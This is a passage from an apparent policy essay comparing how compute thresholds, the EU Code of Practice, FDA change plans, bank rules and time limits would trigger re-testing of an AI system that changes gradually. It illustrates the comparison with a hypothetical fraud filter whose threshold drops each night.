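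These triggers do catch one form of compounding, because they apply to total growth since the last tested model. Twenty updates that each add 7.2% to effective compute multiply it by four, so the twentieth would require a test under a fourfold rule. The time limits were meant to account for better ways of using an existing model, such as fine-tuning or improved prompts and tools, which developers and users find over time and which can increase its abilities without much additional training.

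However, compute is a poor measure of how much a deployed system has changed. Shao's coding agent became much less safe without any change to its weights, so a rule based on training compute would not have required a new test. The fraud filter could also move its threshold to 0.50 with very little computation.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets several triggers for new tests and updated reports. Its safety chapter covers developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers that sign the chapter agree to run lighter tests at points they set in advance, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development or the access users have. They also agree to update their report to the AI Office when they have reason to think a model's risks have materially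 changed, for example because of further training or new tools. For their most capable models on the market, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The six-month limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the developer recognising that something has changed, but it is long compared with the fastest update schedules. A model that changed every five hours, as Cursor's coding model sometimes does, would go through about 880 versions in six months. A harmful change would lead to an earlier review only if it met one of the Code's other triggers, which depend on the developer's monitoring.

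### The creeping filter under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose the fraud filter's threshold starts at 0.80 and drops by 0.005 every night, that each drop blocks 1% more payments, and that every update passes its automatic test. The bank thresholds apply to capital, so the table replaces them with equivalent limits on the number of blocked payments.

| Rule, applied by analogy | When the filter needs a review |
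|---|---|
| Device plan with a range of 0.75 to 0.85 | Night 11, before the threshold goes below 0.75 |
| AI Act exception with the same range in the documentation | Night 11, if going outside the range affects compliance |
| AI Act exception that says only "adapts to fraud" | No clear point |
| Bank rule, 15% limit, each night separately | Never |
| Bank rule, 15% limit, total since the last approval | Night 15, when blocked payments are up 16% |
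| Fourfold increase in effective compute | Never |
| Six-month limit | After about 180 nights |
| Annual review | After 365 nights |

Much of the difference comes from the width of the range. If the device plan allowed 0.65 to 0.95, the filter could run for thirty nights before it needed a review, and would then be blocking 35% more payments than at the start. The bank rule with a running total would stop it after fifteen nights, because that rule is based on the effect on customers instead of the setting.

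The order changes once the filter's threshold stops moving. Suppose the threshold settles at 0.76, and over the next two years the scoring model becomes less accurate, so the filter blocks more and more honest customers. The threshold stays inside the device plan's range, and there is no further change to measure under the bank rule. FDA doesn't set an expiry date for plans, although it expects manufacturers to keep monitoring their devices. Only a rule with a time limit could guarantee a review, and even the Code's six-month limit might not, because a developer whose model hasn't changed can be exempt from the update.
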